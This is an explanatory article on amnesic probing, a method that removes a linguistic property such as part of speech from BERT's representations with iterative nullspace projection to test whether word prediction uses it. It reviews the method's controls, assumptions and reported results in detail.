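# Amnesic probing: testing whether a language model uses the linguistic information it encodes

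## What a probe shows and what it leaves open

Amnesic probing tests whether a neural network uses a particular piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, to produce its output. The experimenter removes that information from the network's intermediate values, lets the network finish its computation, and measures how much its answers change. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method as an extension of probing, an older technique that can show that a network contains information but not that the network uses it.

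### Layers, representations and masked words

Elazar and colleagues examined BERT, a language model from Google that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018). Text enters BERT as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The smaller of its two main versions assigns each token a list of 768 numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through twelve layers in turn. Each layer recomputes every token's vector, taking into account the tokens on both sides, so "ran" gets a different vector in a sentence about a dog than in one about a tap. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer.

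BERT learns these representations mainly by predicting missing words. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a blank symbol, swaps 10% for a random token and leaves 10% unchanged. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy", the last word may become a blank, become "apple" or stay the same. In all three cases, BERT has to predict the original word from the final-layer vector at that position. An output step uses this vector to compute a score for every item in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Training uses no grammatical labels, so if BERT's vectors contain parts of speech, the network learned them from raw text.

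### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from a network's representations. The researcher runs annotated text through the trained network, keeping its weights frozen, stores the vectors from one layer, and trains the classifier to map each vector to its label. The simplest probe is linear. It scores each label for a vector *h* by computing *Wh* + *b*, where the matrix *W* has one row of weights per label, and predicts the label with the highest score. With twelve parts of speech and BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, *W* has twelve rows of 768 weights. Each row gives a direction in the vector space, and moving *h* in that direction raises that label's score.

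A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline to compare it with. The usual one is the majority baseline, the score of a classifier that always answers with the most common label. Elazar and colleagues report that a linear probe on BERT identified twelve coarse parts of speech with 92.34% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 31.76%. For named entities (names of people, places, organisations and so on), their probe scored slightly higher, at 93.53%, but the baseline was already 86.09%, presumably because most words aren't part of a name. A stricter comparison is with the same probe trained on a randomised copy of the network. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the technique, that even random features contain a good deal of information that a probe can extract.

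### Encoded and used

Suppose the first of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vectors were positive for every noun and negative for every verb, and the output step gave this number a weight of zero in the score of every vocabulary item. A linear probe would then tell nouns from verbs without error, but changing the number would not change BERT's predictions. The vector encodes the difference between nouns and verbs, in the sense that a classifier can recover it, but the word-prediction step does not use that encoding.

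Real networks spread properties over many numbers, and nobody can read the answer off the weights like this. But a real network could still encode a property without using it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a vector may carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They add that a probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. A low score is ambiguous too, since the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

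Belinkov traces the problem to the design of the experiment. Researchers train the network once, on its own task, and then use it only to produce vectors. They train the probe on those vectors in a separate step, for a separate task. Nothing in this set-up connects the probe's results to what the network does next. Early work largely assumed that connection, and some of it held that a linear probe, at least, would find the features the network relies on. Two experiments, from 2019 and 2020, made this hard to believe.

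### Good scores on meaningless labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well a probe does on labels with no linguistic content, which they called a control task. They used ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, and the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English annotated with 45 part-of-speech tags. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and attached it to all the word's occurrences, regardless of context. They drew the random tags in proportion to the frequency of the real ones, so that the two tasks would have similar label counts. A probe can get these labels right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag, and it can only guess for words missing from the training text.

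On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer, which can combine features in more complicated ways, reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores selectivity (Elazar and colleagues use the same word for a different check). Adding the hidden layer reduced selectivity from 26.0 points to 4.5 and raised accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

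They repeated the exercise with dependency edges, where the probe predicts which word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. For the meaningless version, they randomly assigned each word type to point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The one-hidden-layer probe scored 92.3% on the real dependencies and 93.0% on the random ones.

A probe might score well on real tags in the same way, by identifying the word and looking up the tag it usually has. The 97% accuracy would then be partly due to the probe and its training data. Hewitt and Liang found some evidence of this when they compared ELMo's two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), as earlier researchers had also observed, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may be due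 to word identity being easier to extract there. Using a smaller probe partly addresses the problem. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten lowered accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and left accuracy on real tags at 97.2%.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that the control's random task is too unlike language. A word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it must always be one or the other, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputed the premise that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its own probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. That result would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but a different test in the same paper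 suggested the opposite.

These objections concern how to choose a probe and how to divide credit between the probe and the vectors. They do not justify inferring from a probe's accuracy that the model uses the property. A classifier can recover the random tags from a language model's vectors nine times out of ten, though the tags are of no conceivable use to the model. Still, the control task mainly challenges the first half of the usual claim, that the representation encodes the property. Even if ELMo does encode parts of speech, it remains open whether anything depends on that encoding.

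### Properties the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) address that second doubt in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks on a task in which a chosen property was of no use, and then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. From the 392,702 training pairs in the MultiNLI collection, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help to tell one answer from another. They built a similar set in which every subject was singular, and another in which every object was singular.

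For comparison they trained the same networks on ordinary MultiNLI data, cut down at random to the same size, in which the property varied freely. A probe with 200 hidden units then tried to recover the property from each network's sentence vectors, on separate data where guessing would give 50%. They also kept the words that carried the property in the probe's test data out of its training data, so memorising words as in Hewitt and Liang's experiment could not account for the scores. The results for one of the four networks, a recurrent network that averages its word-by-word vectors into a sentence vector, are typical:

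| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| Number of subject | 79.53% | 78.81% |
| Number of object | 76.11% | 75.48% |

Probes found the property about equally well whether or not the network needed it for the task. The second network's training gave it no reason to use tense to draw inferences, so finding tense with a probe would not have shown that the network relied on it.

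The information about tense came largely from outside the task. The networks began with word vectors that someone else had trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, and trained on the full MultiNLI data, the probe's accuracy on tense for this type of network fell from 82.48% to 61.4%, which is still above 50%. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy was again about the same for networks that had no use for tense as for those that might have used it (63.07% against 63.75%).

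One weakness of the design is that an automatic parser decided which sentences were in the past tense. Its labels agreed with those of the established probing benchmark only 89.37% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably slipped through, leaving tense only nearly constant. An artificial version of the experiment avoids this problem by using strings of the letters *a* and *b* as sentences. The first string implied the second if both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it in the network's vectors at well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors retained less of it, which suggests that irrelevant information survives partly because the network has spare capacity.

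In these experiments, Ravichander and colleagues tested only types of network older than BERT and left newer ones to later work. This hardly affects the logical point, because one kind of network that encodes a property it does not need is enough to show that encoding does not entail need. How often a model like BERT encodes properties it does not need is an empirical question. Elazar and colleagues found that, across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the model used the property.

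### Changing the representation instead of reading it

To find out whether a network uses some information, one has to deliberately change that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes too. Such a change is called an intervention. Belinkov describes an early case from 2018, in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number (singular or plural) to adjust a language model's internal vectors while it ran. The adjustment had little effect on word prediction in general, but it improved performance on sentences built to test whether verbs agree with their subjects, so the probe had evidently found information the model used.

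The most direct intervention would be to edit the text. For some questions this works well enough. One can swap "he" for "she", for example, and compare the model's predictions. This is much harder for part of speech, because no edit to a sentence containing "ran" can change the word's part of speech and nothing else. Replacing it with "runner" also changes the meaning and breaks the grammar, and any of these changes could explain a difference in the predictions. Elazar and colleagues also considered intervening on individual neurons, as others had tried, but a property may be spread over many neurons, and there are soon too many combinations to test.

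Amnesic probing alters a model's representation after the layers produce it and before the output step uses it. In the paper's running example, BERT computes its vector for "ran", the experimenter removes whatever in the vector indicates part of speech, and the output step predicts a word from the altered vector. If word prediction relies on part of speech, the predictions should get worse. The input sentence and BERT's weights don't change.

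Because Elazar and colleagues kept the weights fixed, they could not use adversarial training, the best-known way of removing information at the time. That method trains a classifier to predict the property while retraining the network so that the classifier fails, which produces a different network. Belinkov reports that Feder and colleagues (2021) obtained accurate estimates of a property's effect with a method of this kind, but Elazar and colleagues wanted to know what the original BERT does. Adversarial training also tends to leave some of the information behind, as Elazar and Goldberg had found in earlier work and Ravichander and colleagues found when they tried it on their strings of letters.

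Even when a property is removed cleanly, the result needs careful interpretation. Ravichander and colleagues thought that unchanged performance would be the informative result, since it would show that the network did not need the property, whereas a drop in performance would prove little. Barez and colleagues are warier of the first inference, because a network that was using the property may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route.

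Both readings assume that the experimenter has removed the property and nothing else, which requires identifying the part of the vector that encodes it. Elazar and colleagues did this with linear probes, using an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP) that deletes the directions each probe has learned. Amnesic probing therefore shares a weakness with ordinary probing. If a probe gets its accuracy partly from word identity, or from anything else that correlates with part of speech, INLP will delete that information too, and BERT's predictions may then get worse for reasons unrelated to part of speech.

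## The procedure, from removal to behaviour

Amnesic probing first splits the network into two parts. Elazar and colleagues treat the first part as an encoder *h*, which turns an input *x* into a vector *h*(*x*), and the second as a classifier *c*, which turns that vector into a prediction, *c*(*h*(*x*)). In their main experiments, they split BERT after its last layer, so the encoder includes all twelve layers and *c*, the main-task classifier, is only the output step.

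Each input also has a value for some property *Z*. If *Z* is part of speech and the word is "ran", the value is "verb". The experimenter knows this value from annotated text, but the network never receives it. Removing *Z* from *h*(*x*) gives an edited vector, *h*′(*x*). The experiment compares *c*(*h*(*x*)) with *c*(*h*′(*x*)) over many words. Only the vector differs, so any change in the predictions must come from the edit.

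The result applies only to the part of the network after the removal. If BERT used phrase boundaries in its fifth layer but no longer used them by the twelfth, editing the final vectors would not reveal that use. To study the fifth layer, the experimenter computes a separate removal for that layer's vectors, then runs the remaining seven layers and the output step on the edited vectors.

### Iterative nullspace projection

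The removal itself comes from earlier work on fairness. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed INLP to keep attributes such as gender and race out of automated decisions about, for example, hiring or loans. They wanted vectors on which no linear classifier for the attribute could beat the majority baseline, a state they called linear guardedness. INLP takes a set of vectors with their labels and proceeds as follows:

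1. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels. Elazar and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, a standard type that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes. This is the concept classifier, and *W* is its weight matrix.
2. Find the nullspace of *W*, which is the set of all vectors *v* for which *Wv* = 0.
3. Replace every vector with the nearest point in the nullspace. This amounts to multiplying it by a projection matrix *P*, so that *WPh* = 0 for every *h*.
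4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. If its accuracy on held-out text is more than one percentage point above the majority baseline, return to step 2 with the new *W*. Otherwise stop.

After the projection, *Wh* is zero for every word, so *Wh* + *b* equals the constant *b* and the classifier gives every word the same label. For the twelve coarse parts of speech, where the majority baseline is 31.76%, INLP stops once a newly trained classifier scores no more than 32.76%.

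Moving each vector to the nearest point in the nullspace keeps the damage small. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that deleting one direction changes the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between their components along that direction, so two vectors with the same component stay the same distance apart.

One round is rarely enough, because a property can usually be read from many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this with GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single vector regardless of context. At first, a linear classifier could separate male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After they deleted ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", a classifier was still 80.7% accurate. Accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and to 49.3% after 35.

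Each new classifier is trained on vectors that no longer contain the earlier classifiers' directions, so under standard training its own directions are perpendicular to those. The final projection keeps only the directions that none of the classifiers used. Every round removes about as many directions as the property has labels. At that rate, 64 rounds would use up all 768 of BERT's dimensions for a property with twelve labels, and nineteen rounds would be enough for the 41 grammatical-relation labels in Elazar and colleagues' data.

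### An example in three dimensions

Take vectors of three numbers and a property with two values, so that the concept classifier needs only one direction. Suppose that training gives the direction *w* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and that the encoder has produced *h* = (2, 1, 3) for some word. The component of *h* along *w* is

*w*·*h* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2.

To delete it, we subtract 2*w* = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from *h*. The edited vector is *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3), and *w*·*h*′ = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, as required. The matrix *P* = *I* − *ww*ᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix, does this to any vector. It works only when *w* has length 1, which trained weight vectors seldom do, so Barez and colleagues give the general formula, *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*. With *w* = (3, 4, 0), for instance, this formula gives the same *h*′.

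The main-task classifier then takes the edited vector as input. An output equal to the first coordinate changes from 2 to 0.8, while one equal to the third stays at 3. An output with weights *u* changes by (*u*·*w*)(*w*·*h*), so for this word it stays the same only if *u* is perpendicular to *w*. The weights *u* = (0.8, −0.6, 0) meet this condition. That output uses the same two coordinates as the concept classifier, but its value is 1 both before and after the edit. Sharing coordinates with the concept classifier is therefore not enough for the edit to change an output, whose weights must also have a component along the deleted direction.

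If a second classifier still beats the baseline, using the direction (0, 0, 1), another round of INLP turns the vector into (0.8, −0.6, 0), and the output computed from the third coordinate falls from 3 to 0. The experimenter would conclude after one round that this output doesn't depend on the property, and after two rounds that it does. The second conclusion is right only if the third coordinate encodes the property itself rather than something correlated with it.

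### Two measures of change

Elazar and colleagues measure the effect on BERT in two ways. The first is word-prediction accuracy, the share of positions where BERT gives the correct word the highest score. It is easy to interpret, but it misses any change that leaves the highest-scoring word the same.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, written *D*<sub>KL</sub>, compares the whole probability distribution over the vocabulary before and after the edit. If *p* is a word's probability before the edit and *q* its probability after, the divergence is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all words. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

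Imagine a vocabulary of three words, where "ran" is correct:

| | "ran" | "walked" | "runner" | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After a mild edit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| After a severe edit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.46 |

For the mild edit, the sum is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.376 + 0 − 0.139 = 0.237. "Ran" is still the most probable word, so accuracy doesn't change, although "runner" has become four times as likely. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the divergence also rises when an edit improves the predictions. The divergence measures how much the model's behaviour changed, but accuracy is still needed to tell whether the change was for the worse.

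### The random-direction control

Twenty rounds of INLP with twelve labels delete 240 directions, almost a third of BERT's vector space, and losing that many might harm word prediction whichever directions they were. Elazar and colleagues therefore compare INLP with a projection that removes the same number of random directions, built from random vectors instead of trained classifiers' weights. If INLP does more damage, they conclude that the directions it removed were important for the main task. Otherwise, the experiment provides no evidence that the main task uses the property.

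This control removes the same number of directions as INLP, but not necessarily the same amount of information. Suppose the concept classifier has learned to use word frequency because it correlates with part of speech. If word prediction relies heavily on frequency, INLP would harm prediction more than random deletion does, even if the model made no use of part of speech.

The control also becomes very easy to pass when INLP removes few directions. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) applied amnesic probing to networks for natural language inference, using properties with only two or three values. Deleting a few random directions consistently left the networks' accuracy unchanged, so the comparison offered little guidance. They also warn against relying on a single random draw, since results varied widely between draws when they kept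 only a few random directions and deleted the rest.

### The gold-label control

Elazar and colleagues' other control, which they call selectivity, is meant to detect the loss of correlated information. After INLP has removed the property, they give the correct (gold) label back to the model and check whether word prediction recovers.

To run it, they assign each value of the property its own vector of 32 numbers, initially random. For a verb, they append the "verb" vector to the edited representation, which grows from 768 numbers to 800. The output step has no weights for the additional numbers, so they add random weights to its matrix. They then keep the encoder frozen and fine-tune the property vectors and the output step on word prediction until performance stops improving.

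If accuracy returns to its original level, the property alone can make up for what INLP removed. Otherwise, INLP must have removed something that the label cannot replace. For example, INLP might delete whatever distinguishes "cat" from "democracy" along with the part of speech. Giving the output step the label "noun" for both words wouldn't restore that distinction.

Recovery is weaker evidence than it may seem. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that INLP may have removed unrelated information for which the model can compensate once it has the label. When they appended the gold label vectors to the original, unedited representations and fine-tuned, accuracy also rose three to four points above that of the unmodified BERT. An edited model that only regains the original accuracy may therefore still have lost a few points' worth of other information. The control also retrains the output step,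 so it tests what a new output step can do with the edited vector and the label, which may differ from what BERT's own output step was doing before.

Elazar and colleagues considered using Hewitt and Liang's control task as a further check but decided it didn't suit their purpose. Classifiers solve that task by recognising individual words, so running INLP on them would delete information that distinguishes one word from another, which a model needs to predict words. Accuracy would fall whether or not BERT used part of speech, so the fall would be weak evidence of whether removing part of speech had been a valid test. They ran it anyway for completeness and found that accuracy fell more slowly than when they removed the real properties, but faster than when they removed random directions.

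### From measurements to a conclusion

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, arrange the method as a sequence of four tests: whether the vectors contain the property, whether removing it harms the main task, whether the harm exceeds that of random removal, and whether gold labels repair it. If an ordinary probe cannot beat the majority baseline, the experiment ends there, because Elazar and colleagues take this to mean that the model has no such information to use. Otherwise, their rule for interpreting the results is roughly this:

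| Main task after removal | Random directions | Gold labels | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly worse | Less harmful | Restore performance | The main task uses the property |
| Clearly worse | Less harmful | Restore it only partly | Some of the harm comes from losing other information |
| Clearly worse | As harmful, or more so | Either result | No evidence that the main task uses the property |
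| Little or no change | – | – | The property is not a significant factor in the main task |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. When random deletion does just as much harm, the experiment has failed to separate the effect of removing the property from general damage, so the property may or may not be important. INLP failed this comparison for two of three properties when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the BERT experiments. When performance hardly changes, however, Elazar and colleagues regard the result as evidence that the model does not use the property.

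The rule can't be used to rank properties by importance, because removing a property with 41 labels deletes many more directions than removing one with two, and the larger deletion tends to do more harm for that reason alone. Elazar and colleagues therefore avoid claims such as "dependency information is more important than POS", and leave relative importance open.

### What the conclusions assume

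Dobrzeniecka and colleagues write that the effectiveness of amnesic probing depends entirely on how well the property is removed. The concept classifiers have to find all the information about the property that the main task could use. If they miss some, the main-task classifier can keep using it, performance doesn't drop, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the property is unimportant. In a talk in February 2021, Elazar and colleagues said that INLP is guaranteed to remove all linear information only "given the usage of a good classifier".

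The stopping rule can also leave information in the vectors, particularly when one label is much more common than the rest, as with named entities, where the majority baseline is 86.09%. Suppose a classifier could still use the edited vectors to raise its estimate that a certain word belongs to a name from 5% to 40%. It would still answer "not a name", so its accuracy would be no better than the baseline and INLP would stop. But the difference between 5% and 40% could be quite useful for predicting the word.

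BERT adds special marker tokens to its input. Elazar and colleagues did not edit the vectors of these tokens, because they had not trained INLP on them. Later layers combine information from all positions, so after an edit to an earlier layer they could in principle recover some of the property from the markers.

An experiment by Rozanova and colleagues gives a good reason not to infer that a property is unused when removing it leaves behaviour unchanged. They treated the correct answer to the main task as the property and removed it with INLP. In one network, a probe's accuracy at predicting the answer fell by 37.49 points, but the network's own accuracy fell by only 1.57 points. To answer correctly, the network must receive information about the answer in its input vector, so INLP had evidently left enough of it behind.

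The concept classifiers must also detect only the property. Otherwise, removal may harm the main task by deleting correlated features, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model uses the property. Elazar and colleagues mention word position, which correlates with grammatical function. A concept classifier for grammatical function could improve its score by using position, and its training would not discourage this. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), the classifier still had non-zero weights on other features even in a set-up designed to make it learn only the property's own. The gold-label control detects this error if the label can't replace the lost feature, but the more closely the two correlate, the more of the lost performance the label can restore.

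Another assumption is that the relevant information is linear, since INLP deletes only what linear classifiers can learn. After the 35 rounds on the GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen to 49.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a small neural network with one hidden layer, which still identified the gender association of 85.0% of the words. If the rest of the model can use such non-linear traces, its performance may not drop, and the experimenter will again wrongly conclude that the model does not use the property.

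Elazar and colleagues reasonably defend edits to the final layer by arguing that the output step only multiplies the vector by a matrix, so it shouldn't be able to use information that linear classifiers can't find. Rozanova and colleagues make the same argument about the linear output layer of their networks. The argument holds for each word's score separately, but choosing the highest score is not a linear operation. For example, four equally common words might have vectors at the corners of a square, with two nouns at opposite corners and two verbs at the others. A linear classifier trained in the usual way to separate nouns from verbs would find no useful direction, because any direction that favours one noun counts against the other. INLP would therefore leave the vectors unchanged, yet an output step with one set of weights per word could still identify all four correctly. Only experiments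 can show how often something like this happens in BERT's final layer.

The defence doesn't extend to earlier layers, whose vectors go through further non-linear processing. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers can sometimes recover a property after its removal, and that a probe on a later layer occasionally did better than it had before the removal. They designed amnesic probing so that a non-linear removal method could replace INLP once one became available. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a candidate, which uses the gradients of neural-network probes to determine how to move each vector.

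Finally, the part of the network after the cut has to work normally on edited vectors, although it was not trained on them. If it does not, performance drops for reasons unrelated to the property, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model uses the property. One difference is that edited vectors are often shorter. *Shielded Representations* points out that each projection tends to shorten the vectors, and that over many rounds their length approaches zero. In the three-dimensional example, the length falls from 3.74 to 3.16 after one round and to 1 after two. If an edit only shortened a vector, a purely linear output step would still rank the words in the same order but give them more similar probabilities, so the divergence would rise while accuracy stayed the same.

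INLP may also replace the property with a value that the network doesn't normally receive. It sets the component along *w* to zero for every word. If this component lies between 1.5 and 2.5 for all real words, zero is an extreme value that no text would produce, and the rest of the network won't treat it as a lack of information about the property. The random-direction control accounts for some of this disruption, since random projections also shorten vectors and set components to zero. But it can't account for all of it if BERT's vectors are unusually long or far from zero along the concept classifiers' directions.

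Elazar and colleagues warn that the information they remove only approximates the property, and they advise caution about causal interpretations. They also doubt that a network must represent part of speech separately. BERT's training never required it to separate the information that "ran" is a verb from the information that it is in the past tense, and a single direction might carry some of both. In that case, no projection could remove all of the part-of-speech information and leave the tense intact, however good the classifier that chose the direction.

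## The first experiments on BERT

Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing to test which of six properties BERT uses when it predicts words. They ran the experiments on the smaller of BERT's two main versions, in the "uncased" variant, which turns all text into lower case. Three of the properties came from the English UD Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences: coarse part of speech (12 tags), fine-grained part of speech (45 tags), and dependency relation (41 labels), which is a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as "subject" or "object". The other three came from the English part of OntoNotes, another annotated corpus: named-entity type (19 labels), whether a word begins a phrase, and whether it ends one. For each property, they ran INLP on the vectors of 100,000 randomly chosen tokens.

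### Predicting visible words

In the first set of experiments BERT received complete sentences, so the word it had to predict was already in the input. Elazar and colleagues included this setting because most probing studies use vectors from complete sentences. Reproducing a visible word is easy, and the unedited model managed it about 94% of the time. They then edited the vectors of the final layer. All figures except the counts of directions are percentages:

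| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (majority baseline) | Word accuracy before removal | After INLP | After random deletion | After INLP, with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.00 (11.44) | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 (13.22) | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 (31.76) | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
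| Named entities | 133 | 93.53 (86.09) | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 (59.25) | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 (58.51) | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Removing it with INLP lowers word accuracy by 32.20 points, while deleting 264 random directions lowers it by only 4.47. Restoring the labels raises accuracy to 97.26%, about what the unedited vectors reach when they get the labels too. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is also much larger after INLP (3.21) than after random deletion (0.36). For the fine tags, the gap in accuracy between INLP and the random control is even wider, at 44.16 points, but 585 directions are three-quarters of BERT's vector space, and deleting that many does great damage whichever ones are chosen. Removing named-entity information lowers accuracy by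 10.86 points, against 1.44 for the control.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT also uses dependency labels, but the evidence for this is much weaker. INLP lowers accuracy to 7.05% by removing 738 directions, but removing 738 random directions lowers it to 12.31%, which accounts for about 82 of the 87 points lost. Providing the gold labels restores accuracy only to 73.78%, from which Elazar and colleagues infer that INLP also removed unrelated features, partly because it removed so many directions.

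Removing phrase boundaries, by contrast, has almost no effect on BERT's predictions. A probe finds them with 83 to 85% accuracy, about 25 points above the baseline, but removing them raises word accuracy by 0.21 points for phrase starts and 0.32 for phrase ends. The divergence is only 0.01 in both cases, so the removal hardly affected even the words that BERT ranked lower. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT's output step does not use phrase boundaries and that the information even harms prediction slightly. Such a small improvement is weak evidence of harm, but the removal clearly made little difference. This surprised them, since phrase boundaries are closely tied to sentence structure, and they suggested that BERT might process the boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer use them by the last.

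### Probe accuracy and importance

Elazar and colleagues state in their abstract that a property's probe accuracy does not correlate with its importance for the task. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). They report a coefficient of "8.5", evidently 0.085 times 100, with a p-value of 0.871. Ranking the six properties in the table by probe accuracy and by word accuracy after INLP gives the same coefficient. Named entities, for instance, have the highest probe accuracy but only the fourth-largest loss in word accuracy.

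With six properties, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A fairly strong relationship could easily go undetected, so the high p-value is poor evidence that there is no relationship.

The ranking by importance is also doubtful. In the table, the more directions INLP removed for a property, the lower the word accuracy afterwards, from dependency labels (738 directions, 7.05%) to phrase ends (22 directions, 94.32%). The ranking may therefore reflect the size of each deletion more than BERT's use of the property.

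Raw probe accuracy is also a poor measure of how strongly BERT encodes a property, because it ignores the majority baseline. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats that baseline moves named entities from first place to last and raises the correlation with the loss of word accuracy to 0.77. This correlation is still not statistically significant, but it suggests there may be a relationship.

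One example is enough to support the more modest claim that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the information. Phrase boundaries appear to be such an example, at least when the word BERT is predicting is included in its input.

### Predicting hidden words

BERT's training mostly involves words that it cannot read off the input. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with a blank symbol in place of the word under study and the rest of the sentence intact. They applied INLP to the final vector at the position of the blank. The unedited model now had to infer the word from its context, and its accuracy fell to about 57%:

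| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before removal | After INLP | After random deletion | After INLP, with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 820 | 71.19 | 56.98 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 20.46 |
| Fine part of speech | 675 | 78.32 | 56.98 | 6.01 | 24.69 | 59.51 |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 84.40 | 56.98 | 33.28 | 54.55 | 66.49 |
| Named entities | 95 | 90.68 | 57.71 | 48.39 | 56.88 | 60.35 |
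| Phrase start | 35 | 85.53 | 57.71 | 56.89 | 57.46 | 60.97 |
| Phrase end | 52 | 83.21 | 57.71 | 56.19 | 57.27 | 60.80 |

For dependency labels, accuracy is exactly the same after INLP as after random deletion, and the divergence is 7.77 in both cases. By the paper's own rule, this is not evidence that BERT uses dependency labels to predict hidden words, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

The number of directions explains why. The count includes one direction per label in each round of INLP, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the 820 directions to 20 rounds with 41 labels each. BERT has only 768 dimensions, so the directions cannot all be independent. The classifiers for different labels may partly share directions, in which case the count overstates what INLP has removed. In one of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' runs, the count was 738 directions, but INLP reduced the number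 of independent dimensions by only 425.

Random directions hardly ever overlap in this way, so removing 820 of them removes everything and leaves a vector of zeros. INLP evidently did the same here, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that it removed all the information. The output step then receives the same input at every position, so it predicts the same word everywhere. The 4.67% is presumably how often that word, probably a very common one, is correct. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also got exactly 4.67% when they deleted 779 random directions in one experiment and 900 in another.

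This also changes how to interpret the gold-label control. If every edited vector is zero, the retrained output step receives only the dependency label, so 20.46% is roughly how often the word can be guessed from the label alone. With visible words, the same control reached 73.78%, so the edited vectors in that experiment must still have contained a good deal of information about the word, even though BERT's original output step got only 7.05% of words right from them. Part of the control's recovery may therefore come from retraining the output step on information that INLP did not remove.

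Elazar and colleagues also plotted word accuracy after each round of INLP and found that it fell more steeply than when random directions were deleted. Such curves can show a difference that has disappeared by the last round. But when a gap appears partway through, INLP has removed only some of the directions, and a classifier can still predict the property from the rest.

Removing either set of part-of-speech tags, or the named entities, again lowers accuracy more than removing random directions does. For the coarse parts of speech, the drop is 23.70 points, about ten times the drop from random deletion. This time, removing phrase boundaries also lowers accuracy more than the control does, by 0.82 points against 0.25 for phrase starts and 1.52 against 0.44 for phrase ends. These effects are small, but by the rule that Elazar and colleagues apply elsewhere, they are evidence that BERT makes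 some use of phrase boundaries when it has to infer a word. Their main example of a property that BERT encodes but doesn't use therefore holds only for visible words.

The results with gold labels also need more cautious interpretation here. With the coarse parts of speech restored, accuracy reaches 66.49%, almost ten points above the unedited model. A blank does not show that the missing word is a verb, so the label gives the output step new information and can compensate for other things that INLP deleted.

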